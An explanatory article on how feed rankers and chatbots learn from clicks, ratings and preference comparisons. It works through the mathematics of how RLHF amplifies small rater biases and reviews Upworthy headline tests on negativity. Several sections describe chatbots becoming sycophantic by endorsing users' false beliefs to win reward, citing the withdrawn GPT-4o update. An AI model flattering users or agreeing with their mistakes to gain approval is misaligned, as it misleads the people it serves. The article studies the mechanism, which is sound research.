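# Attention signals and approval signals: which human biases a trained system learns to exploit

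## What are attention signals and approval signals?

Social media feeds and chatbots both learn from users' reactions. A feed ranker, the program that orders posts or videos for each person, learns mostly from what people click, watch and like. A chatbot learns partly from ratings of its answers. These reactions reflect people's biases, and a system trained on them can learn to exploit those biases. People often complain that feeds favour alarming and hostile posts and that chatbots flatter their users.

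Suppose a woman scrolls past a dozen local news posts one evening and clicks the one whose headline warns of poison in the tap water. The article has little substance, and she closes it without reacting. An hour later she tells a chatbot that she plans to quit her job and open a bakery. The chatbot calls the plan brave and well thought out, and she taps the thumbs-up. The company that runs the news feed now has a record of her click, the chatbot's company has a record of her thumbs-up, and each may train a system on its record.

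Attention signals, such as clicks, time spent on a post, continued conversations and return visits, record what held someone's attention, and the person doesn't necessarily mean them as opinions. Approval signals are judgements that people choose to give, such as likes, ratings, survey answers or choices between two responses. Companies often combine both kinds into a measure of use called engagement, so saying that a system "maximises engagement" doesn't specify which signals it learned from.

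### The common signals

The entries below describe typical products. Many of the entries depend on design decisions that a platform can change, such as whether to show like counts or play the next video automatically.

| Signal | Kind | How deliberate | Before or after seeing the content | How many people give it | Who can see it | What the person is judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Attention | Slightly | Before; only the headline or thumbnail is visible | Nearly every user | The platform | Nothing outright; the item is mostly about others |
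| Dwell time (time spent on a post) | Attention | Hardly at all | During | Every user | The platform | Nothing outright; mostly about others |
| Watch time | Attention | Slightly; stopping takes a decision | During | Everyone who plays a video | The platform | Nothing outright; mostly about others |
| Continued conversation | Attention | Fairly; the user has to write | After one answer, before the next | Many chatbot users | The company | Nothing outright; often about her own affairs |
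| Next-day return | Attention | Fairly, though habit plays a part | After one visit, before the next | Every user either returns or does not | The company | Nothing outright; at most the service as a whole |
| Like | Approval | One deliberate tap | Usually after | A minority of viewers, but a huge total | The poster, often other users | Somebody else's post |
| Heart on a chatbot's message | Approval | Deliberate; may take a long press | After | Very few | The company | An answer, often about herself |
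| Thumbs-up on a chatbot's message | Approval | One deliberate tap | After, often as the chat ends | Few | The company | An answer to her own request |
| Star rating | Approval | Deliberate, on a scale | After | Few | Often the public | Somebody else's film, product or service |
| Survey answer | Approval | Deliberate, but the platform asks first | After | Few; the platform picks whom to ask | The platform | How well an item suited her |
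| Pairwise choice | Approval | Very; it forces a comparison | After reading both responses | Paid annotators and some users | The company | Two answers, to her own question or a stranger's |

Attention signals are plentiful because people give them without trying, while most approval signals are scarce and people choose when to give them. To give a heart on Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, a user has to hold a finger on a message and then select the heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found hearts on roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to close a conversation warmly, so hearts over-represent warm moments. Facebook likes are an exception to this scarcity. Meta (2022) wrote that likes and interactions supply billions of examples,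 while its Show More and Show Less buttons supply far fewer.

The last two columns separate signals that otherwise look alike. A like usually goes to someone else's post and is seen by the poster, while a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer usually concerns the user's own question and is not seen by other users. Both express approval, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to reward the same things.

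Shares and replies don't fit cleanly into either kind of signal. Someone can share a post to recommend it or to ridicule it, and a reply can be furious or grateful. So a reply always shows attention but only sometimes shows approval. Continued conversations are similarly ambiguous. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of Meta's AI characters for social chat, counts a conversation as continued if the user writes again within ten minutes, so a user who writes back to correct a mistake counts as continuing it. Even two approval signals from the same person can conflict. Meta noted that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less content of that kind.

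### How a feed ranker learns

A feed ranker starts with far more material than anyone could look at. For Facebook's Video tab, the system gathers videos that might interest the person, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 1,000, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*. (For Reels, Facebook's short videos, the figure is about 10 to 100, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*.) Other models then predict how the person will respond to each remaining item. The system combines these predictions into a single score for each item and shows the highest-scoring items first. The person's clicks, watches and likes become new training data.

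The score is usually a weighted sum. In the For You feed of X, formerly Twitter, a model predicts the probability of each kind of reaction to a post, and the description that X published with its code gives the final score as a weighted combination of those probabilities:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + \dots$$

The weights decide how much each signal counts, and they can matter more than the predictions. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, worked out from the accompanying notes that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a post people tend to like has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while a post people tend to argue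 with has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With a retweet set at 1, the first post scores 0.05 + 0.054 = 0.104 and the second scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28. These weights are old and are only part of the formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", also had a high weight, and that platforms change these weights often.

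### How a chatbot learns

A chatbot has no stock of posts to choose from. It writes each answer, so training has to change how it writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of the procedure. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. Then comes reinforcement learning, which repeats a short loop:

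1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses.
2. One or more reward signals rate each response.
3. An update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

People cannot rate every response in a loop that runs this often, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This is the reward model. In the usual version, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the records of their choices form the preference data. The reward model gives each response a number $r$, and the training assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is

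$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the whole arrangement: a reward model learns from people's judgements, and a chatbot learns to write what the reward model scores highly. If a compliment regularly tips people's choices, the compliment raises $r$ just as a better argument does. (How far that small advantage grows in the chatbot's behaviour depends on how hard the training pushes, and on the base policy, the model's behaviour before that round of training.)

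In standard RLHF, annotators judge responses by following written guidelines. Han and colleagues object that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities, so they built a reward model from the hearts users gave to the chatbot's responses. They labelled a million responses by whether a user had given each one a heart, and oversampled those with hearts until they made up 10% of the set. The resulting model estimates the probability that a response will get a heart. Training combined that estimate with two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, which still came from annotators' comparisons. OpenAI also added an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, validate and flatter.

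In practice, the two signals mix. Nie and colleagues used approval, in the form of annotators' pairwise choices, as their main reward, but they judged each new version by attention. They ran A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions and compare what they do, and measured how regularly and how much people used the product. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlates with attention. A 10-percentage-point larger share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and happier users may simply be more likely both to give these reactions and to stay active.

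### Why one person's clicks and ratings can disagree

The woman clicked on the tap-water article, but she would probably have given it a low rating if someone had asked her. Most models of users can't account for this, because they infer what people want from what people do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this mistake to that of a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would move the bowl.

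Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. A reflective self chooses whether to leave only when an item fails to appeal. It also decides whether to open the platform at all, and it foresees how the visit is likely to go. The main assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. The platform wants to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

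Four quantities describe the situation. The probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self is $p$, which the paper calls moreishness. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. The average value of an item to the reflective self is $v$, as long as it still wants more, and $W$ is the value of doing something else with the time. If the user visits at all, the expected length of the visit, in items, is

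$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and what the reflective self expects to gain from it is

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the person wanted, and the second covers the part after she was done but could not stop. With $v = 3$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and no moreishness, a visit lasts 2 items on average and the gain is 4. At $p = 0.5$ the average visit lasts 3 items and the gain is 3. At $p = 0.8$ it lasts 6 items and the gain is zero. If $p$ rises any higher, the reflective self stops visiting, so visit length drops from 6 items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness can vary, the setting that maximises time spent leaves the user with no net gain.

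Time spent is not always a bad guide. If a platform raises $q$ and $v$, visits get longer and people are better off. But more moreish content also makes visits longer, and the platform cannot tell the two cases apart from visit length alone. The paper also shows that when the content that holds people longest differs from the content that serves them best, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer at a lower value per item (a string of tutorial videos where one short one would have done). If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising time comes close to maximising benefit.

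Facebook Reels offers a rough real-world parallel. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta began asking people in the feed "How well does this video match your interests?", with answers on a five-point scale. Before the surveys, Meta's recommendations matched people's true interests only 48.3% of the time, according to Meta's own figure in Social Media Today. Those recommendations were based partly on likes, though, so the mismatch was not purely between attention and approval.

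The model also doesn't divide signals exactly along that line. A return visit is an attention signal, but in the model the reflective self decides whether to return, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether people keep coming back as well as how long they stay. The model gives each item a number for how moreish it is but doesn't explain what makes it moreish, so it doesn't predict that threat will hold attention better than, say, kittens. It also treats a survey answer as a possibly noisy measure of what the person gained, with no systematic bias towards praise, so it can't explain the thumbs-up for the bakery plan, though it can explain why the click and the rating differ for the tap-water article.

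### The hypothesis

The hypothesis under test is that the bias a trained system exploits depends mainly on whether it is trained on attention or approval signals. A system exploits a bias when it scores higher on a signal by triggering a regular human tendency, without giving people more of what the signal was meant to measure. If so, attention signals would teach systems to emphasize negativity and threats, because people tend to pay more attention to negative information than to equally strong positive information (the negativity bias). Approval signals would teach sycophancy, because people tend to rate agreement and praise highly.

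The woman's evening fits this explanation, but it also fits several others. The article she clicked on was about the world, while the answer she approved of was about herself. The feed picked an article that someone else had written, whereas the chatbot composed its answer for her. The chatbot may also have tended to praise business plans before anyone trained it on thumbs-up ratings. Given these other differences, the difference in signal may have had very little effect on what each system showed her.

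Several findings would count against the hypothesis. One is a like button that rewards anger at other people, since a like is an approval signal. A defender could answer that a like on an angry post still expresses agreement with the poster, but that answer is fair only if the hypothesis defines flattery in advance. Otherwise, almost any result would fit. Another is a chatbot that learned from continued conversations and return visits and became flattering but not alarmist. A third is a feed that stayed just as hostile after its operator replaced clicks with survey answers. If models flatter before any approval training, the flattery comes partly from the base policy.

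The word "mainly" means that the audience, the task and the starting model can also have some influence on the bias. The hypothesis fails if changing one of them, with the signal held fixed, shifts the bias more than changing the signal does. Examples of attention signals in public feeds and approval signals in private chats cannot settle this, however many there are, because the signal and the setting change together. Approval signals in public feeds and attention signals in private chats provide better evidence.

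## How does a small bias in feedback become a large bias in behaviour?

Feed rankers and chatbots in training both select from a range of possible outputs, shifting towards those that score well on the signal. Any feature that is more common among the high-scoring outputs then becomes more common in what people see, even if nobody chose it and it doesn't cause the high scores. For example, if people like to click on local news, and local news happens to be more alarming than other news, promoting local news will also make the feed more alarming.

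### Selection

Biologists use the Price equation to keep track of this process in natural selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that most learning algorithms fit the same equation. Let $\theta$ be the amount of some feature in an output, and let $w$ be the factor by which selection multiplies that output's share of the total. As long as the outputs themselves stay the same, the average amount of the feature changes by

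$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) = (\text{slope of } w \text{ on } \theta) \times \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the feature tend to gain share. In an invented example, suppose that 20% of the posts in a feed are alarming and that each round of selection gives them 10% more weight than calm posts. After one round their share is 21.6%, a change that would be hard to notice. After ten rounds it is 39%, and after twenty it is 63%.

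The equation is a form of bookkeeping. Frank points out that it is not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't predict which features people will click on or praise. His full version also has a term for changes in the outputs, which in a feed would cover publishers rewriting their headlines to get more clicks.

How far a feature spreads depends on how strongly the signal responds to it, how much it varies across outputs, and how hard the system optimises. The slope in the equation combines the signal's response with the strength of optimisation. The feedback channel mainly affects the signal's response. The variation comes from the posts people write or from the chatbot's base policy, and the developers decide how hard to optimise.

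### The formula for reward-trained models

For a chatbot, the outputs under selection are all the answers it could give to a prompt. Developers usually don't let training pursue reward without limit, because a model that moves too far from its starting point may find odd responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. They subtract a penalty for moving away. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the base policy and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after training, the training tries to maximise

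$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model behaves exactly like the base policy and grows as the two differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so with a smaller $\beta$, training optimises the reward more strongly.

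At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. Adding probability to $y$ changes the total at the rate $r(y) - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right]$, so this rate has to be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) has the full proof, including that this maximum is the only one. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered a result that was already familiar in physics and control theory.

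The formula is easier to read for two responses, A and B, because $Z$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the old odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects her. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model's preference formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{2.007}$, or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training agrees about 88% of the time afterwards.

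The table repeats this calculation for other starting points and penalties. All of it is illustrative arithmetic, and the raters' preference is 55% throughout.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 99% | over 99% |

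At $\beta = 1$, a model that started at 50% copies the raters' split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the match is exact only when $\beta = 1$ and the base policy treats all responses as equally likely. The paper also shows that, with no penalty, if 51% of raters prefer one response, the best policy is to give that response every time.

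Xiao and colleagues get the same result even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the problem, because a larger sample only measures the raters' bias more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar case, in which annotators tend to favour conventional text even between equally correct responses, and a perfectly estimated reward preserves that preference.

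Amplification can also produce the behaviour developers want. If raters prefer the more accurate answer 55% of the time, the same arithmetic produces a model that gives it 88% of the time.

### The same effect in clicks

A bias in clicks can be so small that no single test would reveal it. Suppose a headline has a 1.5% click rate, and a second version of it has a relative advantage of 2.3%, which is what one extra negative word was worth in tests on the news site Upworthy. The second version's click rate is then 1.5345%. To detect that difference with an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% level of significance, a test needs

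$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 2 \text{ million}$$

impressions for each version. This is also illustrative arithmetic.

With 4,000 impressions per version, an invented but more ordinary number, the plain headline would get 60 clicks on average and the negative one 61.4. Chance alone typically moves the difference by about 11 clicks, so the negative headline would win only about 55% of such tests, counting ties as half a win. An editor who looked at the results one by one would see almost no pattern. But 500 of these tests provide two million impressions per version, and a ranker trained on all of them can learn the pattern if the effect is similar across headlines.

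The ranker then amplifies the pattern more when the posts are otherwise similar. Suppose it picks the top post from 1,000 candidates, half of which have the extra negative word, and that the other differences in predicted click rate follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those differences is 10% of the average click rate, the top post has the negative word about two-thirds of the time. If it is 50%, the top post has the word only about 54% of the time, because topic and source matter far more than one word.

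### A theorem about agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when reward training makes a model more sycophantic. They count a response as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Write $A = 1$ for a response that agrees with the false belief and $A = 0$ for one that doesn't. They assume that training can set the probability of each response freely and that it reaches the exact maximum described above. For a given prompt, the rate of agreement then changes by

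$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,e^{r/\beta})}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $p$ is the rate of agreement under the base policy, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average among the others. The covariance is over the base policy's responses. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.) This is the Price equation again, with each response's share multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Sycophancy increases on a prompt if and only if $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

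When optimisation is light, meaning that $\beta$ is large, the change is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses, divided by $\beta$. So a little training increases sycophancy if the mean-gap condition holds, meaning that agreeing responses earn a higher reward on average.

The theorem also covers best-of-N, a simpler way to use a reward model in which the system draws $N$ responses from the base policy and shows only the highest-scoring one. If $U$ is the share of responses that score no higher than a given one, the rate of agreement changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$. As $N$ grows, the result depends more on the highest-scoring responses. The paper is about chatbots, but the algebra also applies to clicks, because a feed ranker that picks one post from a large pool does much the same thing.

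Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one affect the gap. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the mean reward gap equals the average, over all such pairs, of the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response. For a pair where that probability is 55%, the log-odds are $\ln(0.55/0.45)$.

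A reward model won't fit real choices exactly, so the paper allows for error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the model's predicted preferences for these pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The gap is certain to be positive if the average log-odds exceed $\varepsilon / [\delta(1-\delta)]$. With $\delta = 0.1$, an average error of one percentage point gives a threshold of 0.11, which is below the 55% preference's log-odds of 0.20. An error of two points raises the threshold to 0.22, so the theorem no longer guarantees a positive gap.

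The theorem takes the raters' bias as given. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, the amount of sycophancy a model learns from approval could depend on who rates its answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same amplification argument to biases unrelated to agreement, which come from the rater's condition while rating.

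### Testing the theorem

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public benchmarks and added a user's mistaken view. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses.

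The agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The bias is therefore common, although the corrections scored higher on most prompts. The figure was similar across the three reward models, even though the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes behaviour. They split the prompts by the direction of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different chatbot, one that had not yet gone through RLHF. As $N$ increased, the chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on prompts where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the same procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions depending on a gap measured beforehand on another model's responses.

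They also compared that chatbot with an RLHF-trained version of it, which was more sycophantic. This is weaker evidence, since it is a single pair of models and reward training can change many things at once. Sycophancy could also increase overall even if there were a gap on only a minority of prompts, because large gaps, and prompts on which the base policy was undecided, count for more in the average.

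The two sets of responses behind the 30–40% figure came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as in agreement. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident, encouraging prose would then seem to favour agreement, and the researchers didn't control for length or intensity of sentiment. They also tested only public reward models on questions with known answers, so the figure may not apply to commercial reward models or to questions without a known answer, such as whether a plan to open a bakery is good.

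### When a small bias stays small

On prompts where the reward favoured correction, optimisation reduced sycophancy. Harder optimisation generally reduces it further in such cases. Shapira and colleagues also propose a penalty for agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing where the reward favours flattery.

A bias also stays small when the base policy hardly varies. In the theorem, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero if the model almost never agrees with a mistake or almost always does. In the table above, a model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% at $\beta = 0.1$, while one that starts at 50% reaches 88%. This kind of training can't amplify agreement if the model never produces an agreeing response, just as a feed can't promote alarming posts until someone writes them.

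Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower because the Bradley–Terry model treats a near-certain loss as a very large gap in reward. Very light training would reduce agreement a little, but only while $\beta$ is above about 33. Harder optimisation drops the bad responses and favours the other agreeing ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially agreed 50% of the time would agree 98% of the time.

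Optimisation can also reduce agreement even when agreeing responses earn more on average. In a counterexample from the paper, every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and 1% earn 10. Agreement rises under light optimisation ($\beta = 10$) but falls under heavy optimisation ($\beta = 1$), because the few high-reward corrections come to dominate. So the average reward gap is a reliable guide only when optimisation is light. Under heavy optimisation, the outcome depends on the highest-scoring responses of each kind.

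In practice, developers often stop training before the model reaches the maximum described in the theorem. Xiao and colleagues say this reduces the distortion without removing it, since the target is still biased. They add that reward models often overfit their training comparisons, in which case $\beta$ may partly correct the scale of the rewards, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 doesn't have the same effect in every system. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that the reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the training target. Fine-tuning doesn't always make models more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, fine-tuned models' outputs can be more varied than the target.

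The base policy can also matter more than the raters. When Xiao and colleagues had two fairly small language models write pairs of responses, the base policy often gave one response almost all of the probability within the pair, while the reward model's preferences were usually much more moderate. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, because a text's probability falls with every added word. When the base policy favours one response that strongly, a slight preference among raters changes very little unless the optimisation is strong.

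## What do clicks and viewing time reward?

The 2.3% figure for one extra negative word comes from *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 22,743 headline tests run by Upworthy from January 2013 to April 2015. Upworthy spread news stories through social media and at its peak reached more people than the *New York Times*. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a single story. The site showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. The tests covered about 105,000 headline versions, which drew 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million impressions.

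Many of the tests varied only the picture. After the researchers dropped tests with a single headline and merged duplicates, 12,448 tests remained, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. On average, visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw.

### Comparing headlines for the same story

To score a headline, the researchers counted how many of its words appeared on two standard lists, one of 620 positive words (such as "love" and "pretty") and one of 744 negative words (such as "wrong" and "bad"). A ten-word headline with one negative word scores 10% for negativity. A listed word that comes within three words after a negation counts for the opposite list, so "not happy" is negative. The researchers then fitted the model

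$$\ln\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} = \alpha + \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Positive}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{Negative}_{ij} + \text{controls},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the chance that a visitor clicks on headline $j$ for story $i$. The term $\alpha_i$ gives each story its own baseline, because some stories interest people more than others under any headline. The controls are the headline's length, its reading difficulty and its date.

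In relative terms, each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. One negative word moves the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 impressions. According to Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), even five negative words only raise a typical headline's click rate from about 1.13% to 1.22%.

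The effect is small but unlikely to be a fluke. The journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before the researchers had access to the tests they would analyze, and two other word lists gave similar results. Readers also clicked more on negative headlines even though Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet and may have attracted people looking for cheerful stories.

Comparing headlines for the same story matters because bad news is often important. An article about poison in the tap water might get many clicks, whatever its headline, because people want to know whether their water is safe. In each test, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article, so the headlines caused any difference in click rates too large for chance to explain.

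The tests are very strong evidence that headlines affect clicks, and good but less direct evidence that negative words do. Editors chose which headlines had negative words, and those headlines may have differed in other ways too. A headline with "awful" in it may also be more specific, or a better tease. Adjusting for length and reading difficulty removes only some of these differences.

The design also leaves out the choice between stories, which a feed ranker makes all the time. Upworthy's tests hold the story fixed, so the 2.3% measures the effect of negative wording, not negative events. The study's comparison of topics gives some idea of what people chose across stories. Stories about entertainment, LGBT issues and people got more clicks than others. Stories about government and the economy got fewer, but negative words had their largest effect there. A ranker trained on these clicks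 might therefore show less political news overall, while favouring the gloomier versions of what remained.

### Sadness, fear and anger

Robertson and colleagues found that words of sadness raised click rates but words of fear lowered them, contrary to the common claim that clicks reward threat. The estimated effect of anger was too close to zero to establish its direction, although the researchers couldn't rule out a small effect. Before the main analysis, they had predicted that all three kinds of words would raise click rates.

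The table lists these results with the study's other estimates. Each figure is the change in the odds of a click when the feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between headlines. The estimates come from several models, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Length | +4.1% |
| Negative words | +1.5% |
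| Positive words | −0.8% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |

The fear result shows that frightening words did worse than certain other emotional words, but it doesn't show that they did worse than calm ones. The researchers scored emotions by a different method, as each emotion's share of the emotional words in a headline, and left out headlines without any. The model included four emotions, so the comparison is with the four it omitted: anticipation, disgust, surprise and trust.

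Word-list scores are also a rough measure of fear. When eight people rated the fear in a sample of headlines, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the scores. Noise of this sort usually shrinks an effect rather than reversing it, so it can't easily explain why fear lowered clicks. But a headline can describe a danger without using a frightening word. Upworthy's stories were also more often about injustice and inspiration than about dangers to the reader, so a warning about something like local tap water might still have drawn many clicks.

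Robertson and colleagues suggest another explanation. Much of the earlier evidence on fear and anger came from sharing, which is public, while clicking is private. People may share a frightening or infuriating story to warn others or to show whose side they are on, even if fearful or angry words don't make them want to read it. A separate study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, reports the finding in its title. Robertson and colleagues did find higher click rates for some mixed emotions, including outrage and disapproval, but those analyses were exploratory.

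So the attention half of the hypothesis needs narrowing. Upworthy's clicks reward negativity slightly, but the study doesn't support the claim about threats. A ranker that learned only from these clicks would be more likely to promote sad stories than frightening ones.

### Curiosity and novelty

Upworthy's best-known technique, which its editors called the curiosity gap, had little to do with bad news. They tried to write headlines that promised an emotional payoff but left out the detail that would provide it, so readers had to click to find out. Nieman Lab gives the example "This Is What Bullying An Adult For Being Gay Sounds Like", followed by a warning that readers may have done it without realising.

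In one test that Robertson and colleagues use as an illustration, four headlines advertised a story about a girl and some cartoons. The winner, with a click rate of 1.10%, said that the writer had known which cartoon the girl would pick but that it "still crushed me". The loser, at 0.66%, said that her answer revealed something "incredibly troubling" about the world. Both are negative, but the winner reveals less of the story. In another test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work got 0.92%, more than four times the 0.21% for an appeal to people who support the troops. These four examples prove nothing about the average, but they show that click rates for two headlines on the same story can differ by far more than a few negative words would predict.

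Longer headlines also got more clicks, possibly because they had more room for a tease, though the study didn't test this. Because almost every Upworthy headline teased the reader to some degree, the data can't show how negative words would affect clicks on a site with plain headlines.

Novelty may have mattered most. The odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation later in Upworthy's history that a headline ran. Robertson and colleagues think the site's headline style may have worked best while it was new. Nieman Lab takes the decline to mean that negative words lost some of their effect, but the estimate is for headlines in general, and the decline may also reflect changes in the audience or in how people reached the site. If readers do tire of a style, the calculation in the previous section overstates the long-run effect of selection, because it assumed that alarming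 posts would keep the same advantage however common they became.

The age of the data matters for the same reason, since the tests ended in 2015. Upworthy's readers were also not typical of people who read news online. According to Nieman Lab, they leaned towards the progressive politics of younger adults. Nieman Lab raises the possibility that anger would attract more clicks in a more hostile political period, but the archive has no data that could test this. It also records totals for each headline, not individual readers' clicks, so it can't show whether most readers slightly preferred negative words or a few strongly preferred them.

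### How much people differ

The usual explanation for the negativity bias is evolutionary. Someone who misses a danger may die, which is much worse than missing an opportunity, so noticing bad news first helps people survive. In *News, Politics, and Negativity*, Soroka and McAdams (2015) measured viewers' bodily reactions to real news reports and found stronger and longer reactions to negative ones. Drawing on the evolutionary explanation, they argued that news is so negative partly because people attend more to negative information.

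For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) ran the experiment in 17 countries on six continents. The 1,156 participants watched positive BBC reports (such as a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild), negative ones (such as an investigation of war crimes), and one story of each kind from their own country. Sensors recorded heart rate variability, as a sign of attention, and skin conductance, as a sign of arousal. Both were higher on average during the negative reports.

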